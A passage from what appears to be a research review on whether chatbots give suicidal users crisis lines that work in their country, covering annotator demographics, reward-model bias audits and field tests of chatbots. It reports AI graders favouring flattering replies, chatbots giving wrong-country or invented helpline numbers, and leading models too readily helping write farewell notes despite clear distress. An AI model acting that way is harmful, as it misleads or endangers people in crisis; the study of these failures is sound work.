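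Recruitment also affects who represents a country. The Indian annotators in DICES were paid contractors who could work in English, and about four in five of all the annotators Homan and colleagues studied had a college degree. The Indian annotators may have had more in common with American contractors than with most people in India, in which case the study underestimates the difference between the two populations. It could also overestimate the difference, since a second-language reader can miss irony or slang, and the misreading would look like a difference in values. D3CODE has the same weakness because its posts are in English. Community Alignment avoids this by using several languages, but people who rate replies in different languages are no longer judging exactly the same text.

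Annotators still differ widely within groups, however they are grouped. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier research, including the D3CODE work, in which annotators' own moral values or past rating behaviour predicted their verdicts better than broad demographic categories did. They also warn that country averages can hide regional differences and encourage stereotypes. Annotators' views on family and privacy may therefore be more informative than their nationality about whether they think a chatbot should urge a teenager to tell their parents.

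Very little of this evidence concerns self-harm. The published analyses of DICES combine all the safety questions into one verdict and do not compare the United States and India on self-harm. Annotators in *Whose View of Safety?* rated "harm to self", but the question was whether an image harmed the person looking at it. The clinicians rated replies about suicide, but no comparison by country has been published.

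Local facts, such as crisis line numbers, are an even larger gap in this research. None of these studies specified the user's country and varied the crisis line in the reply. To test whether annotators account for the user's country, researchers could show annotators in the United States and Kenya the same message and two replies, one with a working US number and one with a working Kenyan number. Researchers would tell half the annotators in each country that the user was in the United States, and the other half that the user was in Kenya. If annotators in both countries chose the number for the user's country, the problem would lie in prompts that leave the country out. If they favoured their own country's number wherever the user was, better prompts would not be enough, and the developer would have to check the numbers separately.

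## Audits of preference data and reward models

The annotation studies recorded where their participants lived. Developers of commercial chatbots have published much less about the people who rank the chatbots' replies, and most of that is several years old.

### Who ranked the replies

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an early OpenAI project on summarising text, reports a survey of 21 annotators, of whom 45% were American and 30% Filipino. In a similar survey two years later, 17% of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who responded were American. In groups this small, one person changes a percentage by about five points.

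*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined what five companies published about how they trained six families of models. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset from 2022 contains about 160,000 comparisons, all by annotators in the United States, 68% of whom were White. Anthropic chose the most prolific workers and did not screen them for agreement with one another.

Later documents give far less detail. Chalkidis found nothing new about annotators in OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic says that several data work platforms recruit and manage the workers for Claude 3 and Claude 4. Google says it considers gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" Gemini data projects, but does not mention country. Chalkidis's survey ends in September 2025, and a year later *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* noted that public sources still rarely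 reveal which tasks annotators had done before, or whether the same people label unsafe content and rank replies.

Even a full list of the annotators' countries would not show which user they imagined. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired annotators whose rankings and flags for sensitive content agreed to some extent with those of its researchers. Applicants who pictured the same user as the researchers may have had a better chance of being hired. The replies can also suggest where the user lives. If three out of four mention 911, an annotator might reasonably conclude that the user is American.

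Nobody has measured how strong these influences are, but they would not need to be very strong. In the invented example from the theory section, the US number wins once about 57% of annotators assume the user is American. If 17% of the annotators were American and all of them assumed this, only 48% of the others would need to assume it too.

### How an audit traces a bias

To tell whether a reward model has learned a bias, an auditor needs to know how often annotators chose replies with a particular feature and how much that feature alone changes the model's score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured both for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

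The researchers had a language model rewrite a reply to add a feature, such as heavy jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions. Any side effects of rewriting should appear in both, so a difference in score should come mostly from the jargon. The researchers also asked people which version they preferred.

The four reward models in the study were all trained on the same public preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from it, annotators chose the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one reply had a list. For jargon, the equivalent figure was 54.4%, barely above chance. But on the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time for jargon, and only around 15% of the time for lists. A slight bias in the training data can therefore accompany a much stronger one in the reward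 model.

Correlations, which run from −1 to 1, show a similar pattern. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. This does not prove that the training data caused the difference. All four reward models learned from the same data, so there was none trained without it for comparison, and some of the difference could come from the language models that the developers built them on.

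Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by training the models further on pairs in which the reply with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, because the original models had not favoured those features more than people did. A developer who used this method to correct a bias toward US crisis lines could similarly cause the reward model to give them lower scores even for US users.

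An audit of crisis lines would also need a different standard of correctness. For four of the five features, the people who judged the rewritten replies lived in the United States or Britain. Their majority view is a reasonable guide to whether jargon is annoying, but not to whether a phone number works in Nairobi.

### Cultural awareness in ten languages

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests how well reward models recognise culturally appropriate replies. It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each with its own language, and four subjects: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

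Language models wrote all the replies. For the good replies, the researchers gave the models accurate reference material about the culture, and for the bad ones, material that did not match. Three human annotators then checked 200 sets of replies per culture, with agreement above 80%.

The researchers tested two kinds of reward model. Scoring models, like the reward models described so far, return a number. Generative models are language models that judge the replies in writing. The table shows two leading models of each kind.

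| Reward model | Kind | German | Arabic | English | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative | 83.4 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 85.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scoring | 78.1 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scoring | 75.3 | 66.9 | 77.5 | 71.0 |

The generative models did better on average, but the scoring models did better in English. All of the leading models scored well on safety and worst on values. The safety prompts came from datasets of toxic language, so a high safety score is weak evidence of how well a model would judge replies to a suicidal user.

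The benchmark assigns one language to each culture, so it treats English speakers as a single culture. A reward model could answer every English question correctly and still score a US crisis line above a Kenyan one for a user in Nairobi.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what affected the models' scores, using 100 items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. In one version of a reply, they changed the cultural fact but kept the name of the culture. In others, they removed the name, translated the reply or rephrased it. The best models' scores changed most when the fact changed, while the weaker models' scores depended more on the name, the language or the wording. A weak model might therefore give a high score to a reply that mentions Kenya but gives an American number.

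Scores also depended on the language of the reply. The researchers translated replies into all ten languages and scored each translation against the original prompt. None of the scoring models was fully consistent across languages, and two tended to give English replies higher scores.

CARB scores predicted how well a reward model would train a chatbot to answer cultural questions. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the same small chatbot, then tested the copies on such questions. Differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for a general benchmark translated into other languages. But GPT-4o helped write and translate CARB's prompts, checked its replies, and graded many of the chatbots' answers, so a bias in GPT-4o could have made CARB look more predictive than it is.

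To improve the scores, the researchers trained generative reward models to write criteria suited to the culture before judging responses. The training rewarded correct judgments and criteria that made them more likely. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, a seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 62.6 to 78.8. Most of the gain may have come from the new training data, because a rival model's score rose from 54.6 to 75.5 when the researchers retrained that model, which was the same size, on the data without their method.

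### Which countries and opinions score highly

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that a reward model called Starling strongly favored the United States. They first had Starling score short exchanges in which a user asks where the chatbot is from and the chatbot names a country. English-speaking Western countries scored highest, and countries in the Middle East and Africa scored lowest. The researchers then collected 554 opinionated questions about countries from Reddit. On average, Starling rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States.

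The chatbot trained with Starling did not seem to inherit this ranking. This may be because, as the theory section explains, training changes a feature very little if the chatbot's replies rarely vary in it, and a chatbot seldom has reason to say which country it prefers. Crisis lines may be different, since a chatbot answering a suicidal user often has to choose whether to name one.

Ryan and colleagues also compared language models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Training on preferences moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but made little difference relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia. These models are now old, and the result concerns political and social opinions.

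*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined the opinions reflected in seven public reward models, mostly with data from the third quarter of 2024. Elle had each model score the possible answers to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with how people had answered. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overall figure for participants in the PRISM study ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the models. This range is hard to interpret because a model that gives all the answers similar scores will produce nearly even percentages, which may look like a divided public.

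The seven models were more consistent in which demographic groups they favoured, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on American survey questions. They came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. For citizenship the correlation was only 0.05, so the models had no common tendency to favour citizens over non-citizens. All respondents lived in the United States, so the results don't measure how the models treat people elsewhere.

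Elle also told the reward models which group the user belonged to, in three ways. This barely changed the scores, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the extra information. Giving a reward model the user's country, for example by adding "the user is in Kenya" to the prompt, may therefore do little to remedy regional bias unless the model has learned from comparisons in which the country affected the choice. Larger and newer models may respond better. It may also be easier for a model to use the country to judge whether a phone number is right for the user than to infer the user's opinions.

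*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 27 reward models and found that a high rank on a standard benchmark did not guarantee less social bias. Leading models scored replies that went against stereotypes higher for race and religion, but scored stereotypical replies higher for gender and profession. Averaging the four categories made the models look neutral. An audit of crisis lines could miss bias in the same way if a model scored US phone numbers above Kenyan ones but below British ones, so auditors should report results for each country separately.

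### Annotators or pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, so it may favour some replies before it is trained on any human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

Researchers asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same division across 54 prompts. Llama-based models gave relatively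 higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave those words, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In further runs, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after roughly that many. The gap was also still large in a pair of models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

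This is strong evidence that pretraining can influence a reward model's values, but the study tested single words, not countries or crisis lines. OpenAI's self-harm prompts supplied at most about 3,100 comparisons, far fewer than 100,000. But few of the 100,000 comparisons can have had much to do with love or freedom, so comparisons directly between a US crisis line number and a local one might change the default much faster.

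Regional bias may also come from the example conversations that developers usually train a language model to imitate before using any preference data. Ryan and colleagues tested models on transcripts of a game in which one player describes a word and the other guesses it. Before training on example conversations, the models did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. In one case, this training raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. The later training on preferences had much less effect.

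For crisis lines, the sources of bias may well reinforce one another. If most of the advice about suicide in a language model's training data is American, the model is likely to give US numbers, and annotators who recognise the numbers may reward them. The US number in the OpenAI baseline's printed reply is consistent with this, but one reply isn't enough to tell how much each source contributes.

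### What this means for model graders

The evidence suggests that having a language model rank replies instead of human annotators would often replace one set of assumptions with another rather than remove the bias. Starling's preference data came from GPT-4, not from people, and the reward model still put the United States above almost every other country. The preference may have started with people, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly on human comparisons, but using GPT-4 in place of annotators did not remove it.

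Model graders can also have stronger biases than people. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the more flattering reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Graders do have some advantages. Generative models took seven of the top ten places on CARB, so they may contain more information about other countries than a typical scoring model. A developer can also run the same grader on thousands of prompts that differ only in the user's country, which would be too tiring for a human annotator. If the grader makes a mistake, the developer can change its instructions and rerun the whole set.

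However, a single grader makes the same mistake every time, with no disagreement between annotators to reveal it. Using several graders from different companies would help only if their errors differed. The reward models that Elle tested had different developers but still tended to favour the same groups. For crisis lines, giving the grader an up-to-date list of services, as the second section suggested, would make its answers depend less on what it learned in training.

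### Annotators under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes the annotator's state of mind as another source of bias. It hypothesizes that people who work for long periods under stress begin to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort, mirror the user's feelings and take longer to suggest outside help. Ranking replies to self-harm requests could itself be distressing enough to cause this.

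The paper models the effect with a simple formula:

average preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share of annotators who would normally prefer a reply, f is the share of judgments made under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the preference. If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises the preference in those judgments by 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises from 50% to 53%, which creates a score gap of 0.12. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in the theory section, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the comforting reply by about 3.3.

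These numbers are illustrative. The paper reviews evidence that content moderation causes psychological strain, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot replies. It makes five predictions and sets out an audit protocol and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no measured effect on annotators or chatbots. It predicts that annotators will increasingly prefer comforting replies as they see more distressing material. Only a developer with records of individual annotators could check this. It also predicts that affected chatbots will respond to suicidal thoughts with more support and fewer formulaic refusals. This would be hard to attribute to strain, since a developer might train for it on purpose.

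The hypothesis is still useful for studying regional bias, because companies often hire annotators through a few vendors with teams concentrated in particular regions. If a team in Manila prefers warmer replies than a team in Ohio, the cause could be culture, workload or both. A developer can't tell which from the annotators' countries alone, and would need to compare people in the same place under different working conditions or follow the same people over time.

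### A test with crisis lines

None of these audits tested whether a reward model scores replies to the same self-harm message differently when they give crisis lines from different countries. Anyone could run this fairly simple test on public reward models.

The auditor would write several dozen messages from users in distress, each in a version that mentions no country, a version that places the user in the United States and a version that places them in Kenya. Every message would get two replies with identical wording except for the crisis line, one American and one Kenyan, both checked beforehand. The measurement is the difference in score:

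D = r(message, reply with US line) − r(message, reply with Kenyan line)

A positive D favours the US line. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a D of 1.39 predicts that 80% of annotators would choose it. Since reward models can use different scales, the auditor should also report how often D is positive. If the model scores the US line higher when the user is in the United States, the other two versions would separate these cases:

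| Higher score when no country is given | Higher score when the user is in Kenya | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US line | Kenyan line | The model uses the country if it has it, and otherwise assumes an American user |
| US line | US line | The model favours US lines wherever the user is |
| Kenyan line | Kenyan line | The model uses the country and has no American default |

The US line's number, 988, has only three digits, and a reward model might score replies with short or familiar numbers higher. Replies with invented numbers of various lengths would help to measure this. The auditor should also include replies that give general advice or ask where the user is, because a model might score both above a reply with any specific number. Repeating the test with other countries and languages would show whether the result is specific to Kenya.

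To find where the preference comes from, the auditor could search Anthropic's published comparisons for pairs in which only one reply gives a US crisis line, and count how often annotators chose that reply. The auditor could then train two reward models from the same language model, one with those pairs and one without. If D is the same for both, the preference probably comes from pretraining or the rest of the data. If D is smaller for the model trained without the pairs, the annotators' choices contributed to it. Repeating this with Llama and Gemma would show how much D depends on the starting model.

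A large D would be a reason to test the chatbot too, since Starling's ranking of countries did not seem to carry over to the chatbot trained with it.

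## Field tests: which crisis line chatbots give users in different countries

The simplest way to find out whether a chatbot gives local crisis lines is to write to it as someone in distress and see which service it names. This shows what a user would have seen, but not why. A wrong number could come from the trained model, from written instructions added by the company that runs the chatbot, or from separate safety systems the company may run alongside the model.

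Small error rates matter because so many people use chatbots in a crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of ChatGPT users worldwide have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people. If ChatGPT gave 1% of them a crisis line number that didn't work in their country, it would affect about 13,500 people a week.

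### Emergency numbers from 29 chatbots

In August 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski published a test of 29 chatbots in the journal *Scientific Reports*. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 of them were meant for mental health care and five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

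The researchers based their messages on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess suicide risk. The messages grew more alarming, from a user feeling very depressed to one about to act. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, the researchers looked for a consistent and responsible reaction, the correct emergency number, advice to contact a specialist, and a clear statement of the chatbot's limits.

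No chatbot met the standard for an adequate response. The researchers rated 15 of the 29 (52%) as marginal and 14 (48%) as inadequate. These ratings combine several criteria, so the 48% is not the share of chatbots that gave a wrong phone number. Scienceline reports that 23 of the 29 suggested emergency care, which means at least eight of the inadequate ones did.

Of those 23 chatbots, 18 first gave a number for a different country, so at most five (17% of all the chatbots tested) gave the right one first. Most of the wrong numbers were American, according to Wroclaw Medical University.

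The researchers then told the chatbots where the user was. In Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk*, Pichowicz says that only slightly more than half gave the correct local number. He does not say whether he means half of the 23 or half of the 29, so the count could be as low as 12 or 15, both well above five.

The improvement suggests that many of the chatbots could produce the right number but had defaulted to another country's. The rest failed even when given the user's country. They may have lacked the number or ignored the location, as the reward models in Elle's study largely ignored information about the user.

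Emergency numbers are an easy test. Most are short and well known, and they rarely change, whereas crisis lines open, close and change numbers. A chatbot that can't give the right emergency number after learning the user's country will probably do no better with crisis lines.

Most of the chatbots were specialised apps, so the figures are weak evidence about the most widely used products. Emily Haroz of the Johns Hopkins Center for Suicide Prevention told Scienceline that the scripted messages may not represent what real users write, though she considered the results relevant.

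### Five models with no information about location

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested more messages on fewer models. They sent 2,046 messages from 12 public mental health datasets, three times each, to five models: DeepSeek-V3.2, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and the older GPT-4o mini. The models received only the message, with no instructions, earlier conversation or stated country. The study was limited to English.

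A language model first labelled the messages by type of crisis, marking 380 as suicidal ideation, 139 as self-harm and about 60% as no crisis. The researchers dropped two messages that the model could not label consistently, which left 30,660 replies.

The researchers write that chatbots tested outside the United States still commonly gave generic or US-centric contact information. They do not report how often this happened or which models did it most.

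A model normally has no information about a user's location unless someone includes it. The tests show which country the models default to when the only clue is that the person writes in English. Defaulting to the United States has some basis, since it has more native English speakers than any other country, but it does harm when the reply gives only an American number.

The scoring should have penalised this, because a reply to a message expressing suicidal ideation could earn the top score of 5 only if it offered resources suited to the user's location. An otherwise good reply without them earned 4. Yet GPT-5 nano averaged 4.93 on these messages and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 4.84. GPT-4o mini had the lowest average, at 3.67.

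GPT-5 nano may have deserved some of its score, because the researchers note that it sometimes listed helplines by region. But the judge, another language model called GPT-4o mini, was given the message, the type of crisis, the reply and the scoring guide, but no country, so it could not check whether a US number was local. It may have given full marks to any reply that named a specific service. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of localisation, and a developer who trained a chatbot to score higher could end up rewarding US numbers.

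### A test from London

In December 2025, a journalist in London told several chatbots about being in distress and asked directly for a crisis line. Only ChatGPT and Gemini gave accurate lists of services for Britain the first time. The journalist then used a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from another country, and both chatbots gave appropriate numbers for the country selected.

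Both chatbots changed their answers when a VPN changed the user's apparent location, so they were probably using the location of the connection. However, the test was informal and used direct requests for a crisis line, which are much easier to recognise than hints.

### Tests that count any referral

Some larger recent tests check whether a chatbot refers users to help, but their published summaries do not mention whether the service operates where the user lives. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes one by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 dialogues, which Scale AI used to test 25 advanced models. In about 35% of the dialogues, the models recognised the distress but offered no useful resources.

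Other researchers posed as teenagers in conversations with chatbots. General-purpose models failed to refer them to services such as helplines in about 25% of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

A referral can also come late. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* describes a test in which only three of seven chatbots gave a specific phone number. Two of them, Claude and a Character.ai chatbot, did so only two messages after the user had revealed suicidal thoughts. Claude suggested 911, and Gemini suggested the US suicide prevention line. The test used earlier versions of the chatbots.

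Localisation can help only users who receive a referral. If a chatbot refers 65% of users in crisis and 90% of those referrals work in the user's country, about 59% of users get a service they can reach. Perfect localisation would raise this to 65%, while referring every user, with the same share of working numbers, would raise it to 90%. A developer who measures only referrals would miss those that don't work in the user's country, since a US number given to someone in Nairobi would count as a success.

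Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that offers support by text message, said that people have contacted the service after learning about it from chatbots, UA.News reports.

### How ChatGPT finds a local crisis line

A company can localise its product without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a system built with ThroughLine, the New Zealand company whose helpline directory we covered earlier. The system has to detect distress, work out where the user is and find a service there.

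OpenAI's systems look for signs of distress in what a user types or in web pages open in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas. If they find any, the user may see a small message such as "Help is available", with a one-click way to contact a helpline.

A separate detector can catch messages that a chatbot misreads, even if both use the same model. In one example from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, the user had drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do before they were gone. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to classify the message, it labelled it suicidal ideation. When they sent the same message as a user would, it replied as if the person were leaving a job, with a checklist that included returning company property.

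Requests like this remain difficult for newer models. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 simulated conversations run by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models were much less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

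Experts disagree about what counts as a crisis, so there is no perfect standard for a detector to match. Four experts labelled 206 of the messages collected by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, and their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. A more sensitive detector will show helplines to more novelists and students, but it will miss fewer people who need them.

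OpenAI says it chooses resources based on the user's location but does not explain how it determines that location. The London test suggests that the internet connection plays a part. If so, many VPN users would get resources for the wrong country, including people who hide their location because they fear the police. A user in Toronto who is worried about a friend in Lagos would also get Canadian resources when the friend needs Nigerian ones.

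A chatbot that knows a user's location may still have to ask which crisis line would suit them. A Polish speaker living in London might prefer a line in Poland, where staff would speak their language, though it may not accept calls from abroad.

The system must then find a service in ThroughLine's directory. Some countries have no crisis line, and in others the only one may be closed or may not serve the user's age group. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that chatbots use continually updated databases that include each service's opening hours, eligibility rules and users' reports of its reliability.

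Errors at each step add up. OpenAI's description gives no figures, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the detector catches 90% of users in crisis, the system identifies the right location for 95% of those, and the directory has a suitable open line for 90% of the remainder. The system would then show a suitable open line to 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%, of users in crisis. The other 23% would depend on what the chatbot itself wrote.

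The helpline message is separate from the chatbot's reply, so the two could conflict. OpenAI does not say whether the model's input includes the helpline chosen for the user. If it doesn't, a user in Dublin might see a reply that recommends 988, the US line, beside a message that lists an Irish one.

ThroughLine works for OpenAI and is also a contractor for Anthropic, according to the April 2026 Reuters report cited earlier for the size of the network. A shared directory saves each developer from checking more than a thousand services, but one outdated entry could send users of several chatbots to the same number that no longer works. Google's Gemini also gave local services in the London test, though that result does not show where it gets its numbers or whether it uses a similar system.

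### Whether localisation comes from the model or the product

Most people use a language model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT. Software developers can reach the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send it text and receive replies without going through the app.

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' replies through apps and APIs. In March 2026, the researchers put 30 questions about suicide to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. They asked each model every question 100 times through the app and 100 times through the API, for a total of 30,000 replies. Clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question. A language model classified whether each reply answered directly,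 and its classifications matched those of human coders on 96% of a sample.

The table covers the 11 questions that the clinicians considered high or very high risk. The first and last rows come from adding up the published counts.

| Replies to high-risk questions | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question directly | 24.5% | 49.9% |
| Direct answers that included a referral to help | 73.9% | 64.4% |
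| Answered directly without a referral | 6.4% | 17.8% |

An API user who asked a dangerous question was therefore nearly three times as likely to get an answer with no referral. The difference between apps may be larger than measured for companies that show helplines outside the reply, because the researchers saved each app's reply as plain text and may have missed separate messages like the one in ChatGPT.

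A chatbot is not always more cautious in its app than through its API. Gemini answered slightly more questions directly in the app. But when a user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly in all 100 attempts through the API and in none through the app. Caution does not always help the user. Cantor and colleagues point out that a direct answer to such a request can be the right one, and one of the indirect replies they print declines to help and refers the user to the suicide prevention association IASP.

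The study did not check whether the crisis lines were local. All its questions were in English and ten of them mentioned the United States, so an American number would often have been a reasonable response. But the results show that the product can change a model's safety behaviour considerably, and the same is probably true of localisation. Even if a model learned a Kenyan crisis line during training, the information that a user is in Kenya has to come from the user or the product.

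A model that doesn't know where users are can still avoid giving everyone a United States crisis line. One reply that Cantor and colleagues print gives 988 for the United States and Canada and 111 for the United Kingdom, but nothing for other countries. A link to an international directory would cover more people, though all of them would have to take an extra step.

Researchers could separate the model's contribution from the product's by sending the same message through an app and its API from several countries, with and without a sentence naming the country. If the API gives a Kenyan line once the message mentions Kenya, the model can use the country to provide a suitable service. If the API still gives an American number while the app gives a Kenyan one, the product is correcting the model's failure. The researchers should repeat the test in the languages people use in each country, since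 a message in Swahili already suggests that the user is outside the United States. They should also call the lines, because a number with the right country code may no longer work.

### Users outside the consumer apps

OpenAI describes its localised helplines as a feature of its own products. An app that another company builds on an OpenAI model would need its own system to provide local helplines. Cantor and colleagues note that developers use APIs to build mental health chatbots, educational tools for children and video games. A child might tell a video game character that they want to die, even if the game's developer never planned for that conversation.

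Such an app usually sends messages to the model through its developer's server, so a model provider that looked up the connection's location might find a data centre in Virginia when the child is in Manila. The game's developer could pass on the child's country, but only if it knows the country and thinks to include it.

This may help explain why so many of the chatbots in the Polish study gave American numbers. Most were specialised apps, and their developers may have used a general model without localising it. This is a guess, because the accounts of the study do not specify which models the apps ran on.

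The remedy need not be expensive. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers could make many improvements immediately by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. A small company could include the user's country and a short list of checked services in that prompt. Cantor and colleagues question whether such companies have the clinical expertise and resources to build adequate safeguards. Small companies could instead use a maintained directory, so that they at least wouldn't have to check the numbers themselves.

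When people run a freely downloadable model such as Llama on their own computers, no company manages their conversations with it. If they write to it in a crisis, the response depends on what the model learned in training.

### What a wrong number says about its cause

The American phone numbers in these tests may reflect the annotator preferences that OpenAI reported, but a model could also favour US services because of its pretraining, or because the app's developer wrote an American number into the system prompt.

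Chatbots sometimes give wrong numbers for reasons other than assuming the wrong country. Futurism posed as a suicidal user of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that it frequently gave wrong phone numbers. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that models may invent helplines or give ones that no longer exist. Models can also be outdated when a hotline's number changes. In an early test described in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, three chatbots gave a suicide hotline number, but only Bing's was 988.

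A chatbot giving the wrong country's crisis line may be only weak evidence of bias in its preference data, because pretraining can produce the same error. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot trained on rankings that favour US lines gives a US number to a user of unknown location 90% of the time, while one trained without such rankings does so 75% of the time because of its pretraining. If a researcher initially thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be either kind, a US number raises the probability that its rankings were skewed from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75), or about 55%. If pretraining alone produced US numbers only 10% of the time, the same result would raise the probability to 90%. The strength of the evidence depends on how the chatbot would have behaved without the rankings, which none of these tests measured.

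Correct numbers are just as hard to interpret. The British services ChatGPT gave in the London test may have come from a directory that the product searched after detecting distress. OpenAI could have added that directory without changing any preference rankings or retraining its reward model. The same model might still give an American number through the API, which doesn't include the directory.

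## Training experiments with local preferences and rules

A directory of crisis lines can correct one product, but it doesn't change the underlying model. To correct every app that uses the model, a developer has to change the training data, the method for combining ratings, or the written rules that the model learns. Researchers have tried each of these, mostly with offensive language, social norms and laws. Nobody appears to have trained a chatbot on comparisons between responses that list crisis lines from different countries, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether such training would work.

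### Global and local harms

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 prompts per language that might provoke a harmful reply. The writers labelled a harm global if people almost everywhere would recognise it, and local if a reader would need to know the culture or history to recognise it. In one local prompt, a Filipino speaker asked why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

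The researchers built training data in six of the languages:

1. They took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a language model write variations.
2. Two language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 comparisons.
3. They added 30,000 comparisons on general subjects, so that safety made up about 15% of the data.
4. They trained a small chatbot, Aya 23 8B, to imitate the preferred replies, and then trained it further with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

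DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly to reduce a penalty on each comparison:

−ln σ(β ln(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − β ln(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)))

Here y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the chatbot now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before DPO, and σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the Bradley-Terry formula again. The quantity β ln(π / π₀) takes the place of the reward model's score, so pooling annotators who assume different countries causes the same problem as in RLHF.

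The trained chatbot gave 54.7% fewer harmful replies than the original, and its answers to general questions won 71% of comparisons with the original's, but it was worse at translation. In French, harmful replies to local prompts increased even though harmful replies fell by 32.1% overall.

To see whether the two kinds of harm need separate data, the researchers varied the safety prompts used in training:

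| Safety prompts in training | Harmful replies to local prompts | Harmful replies to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

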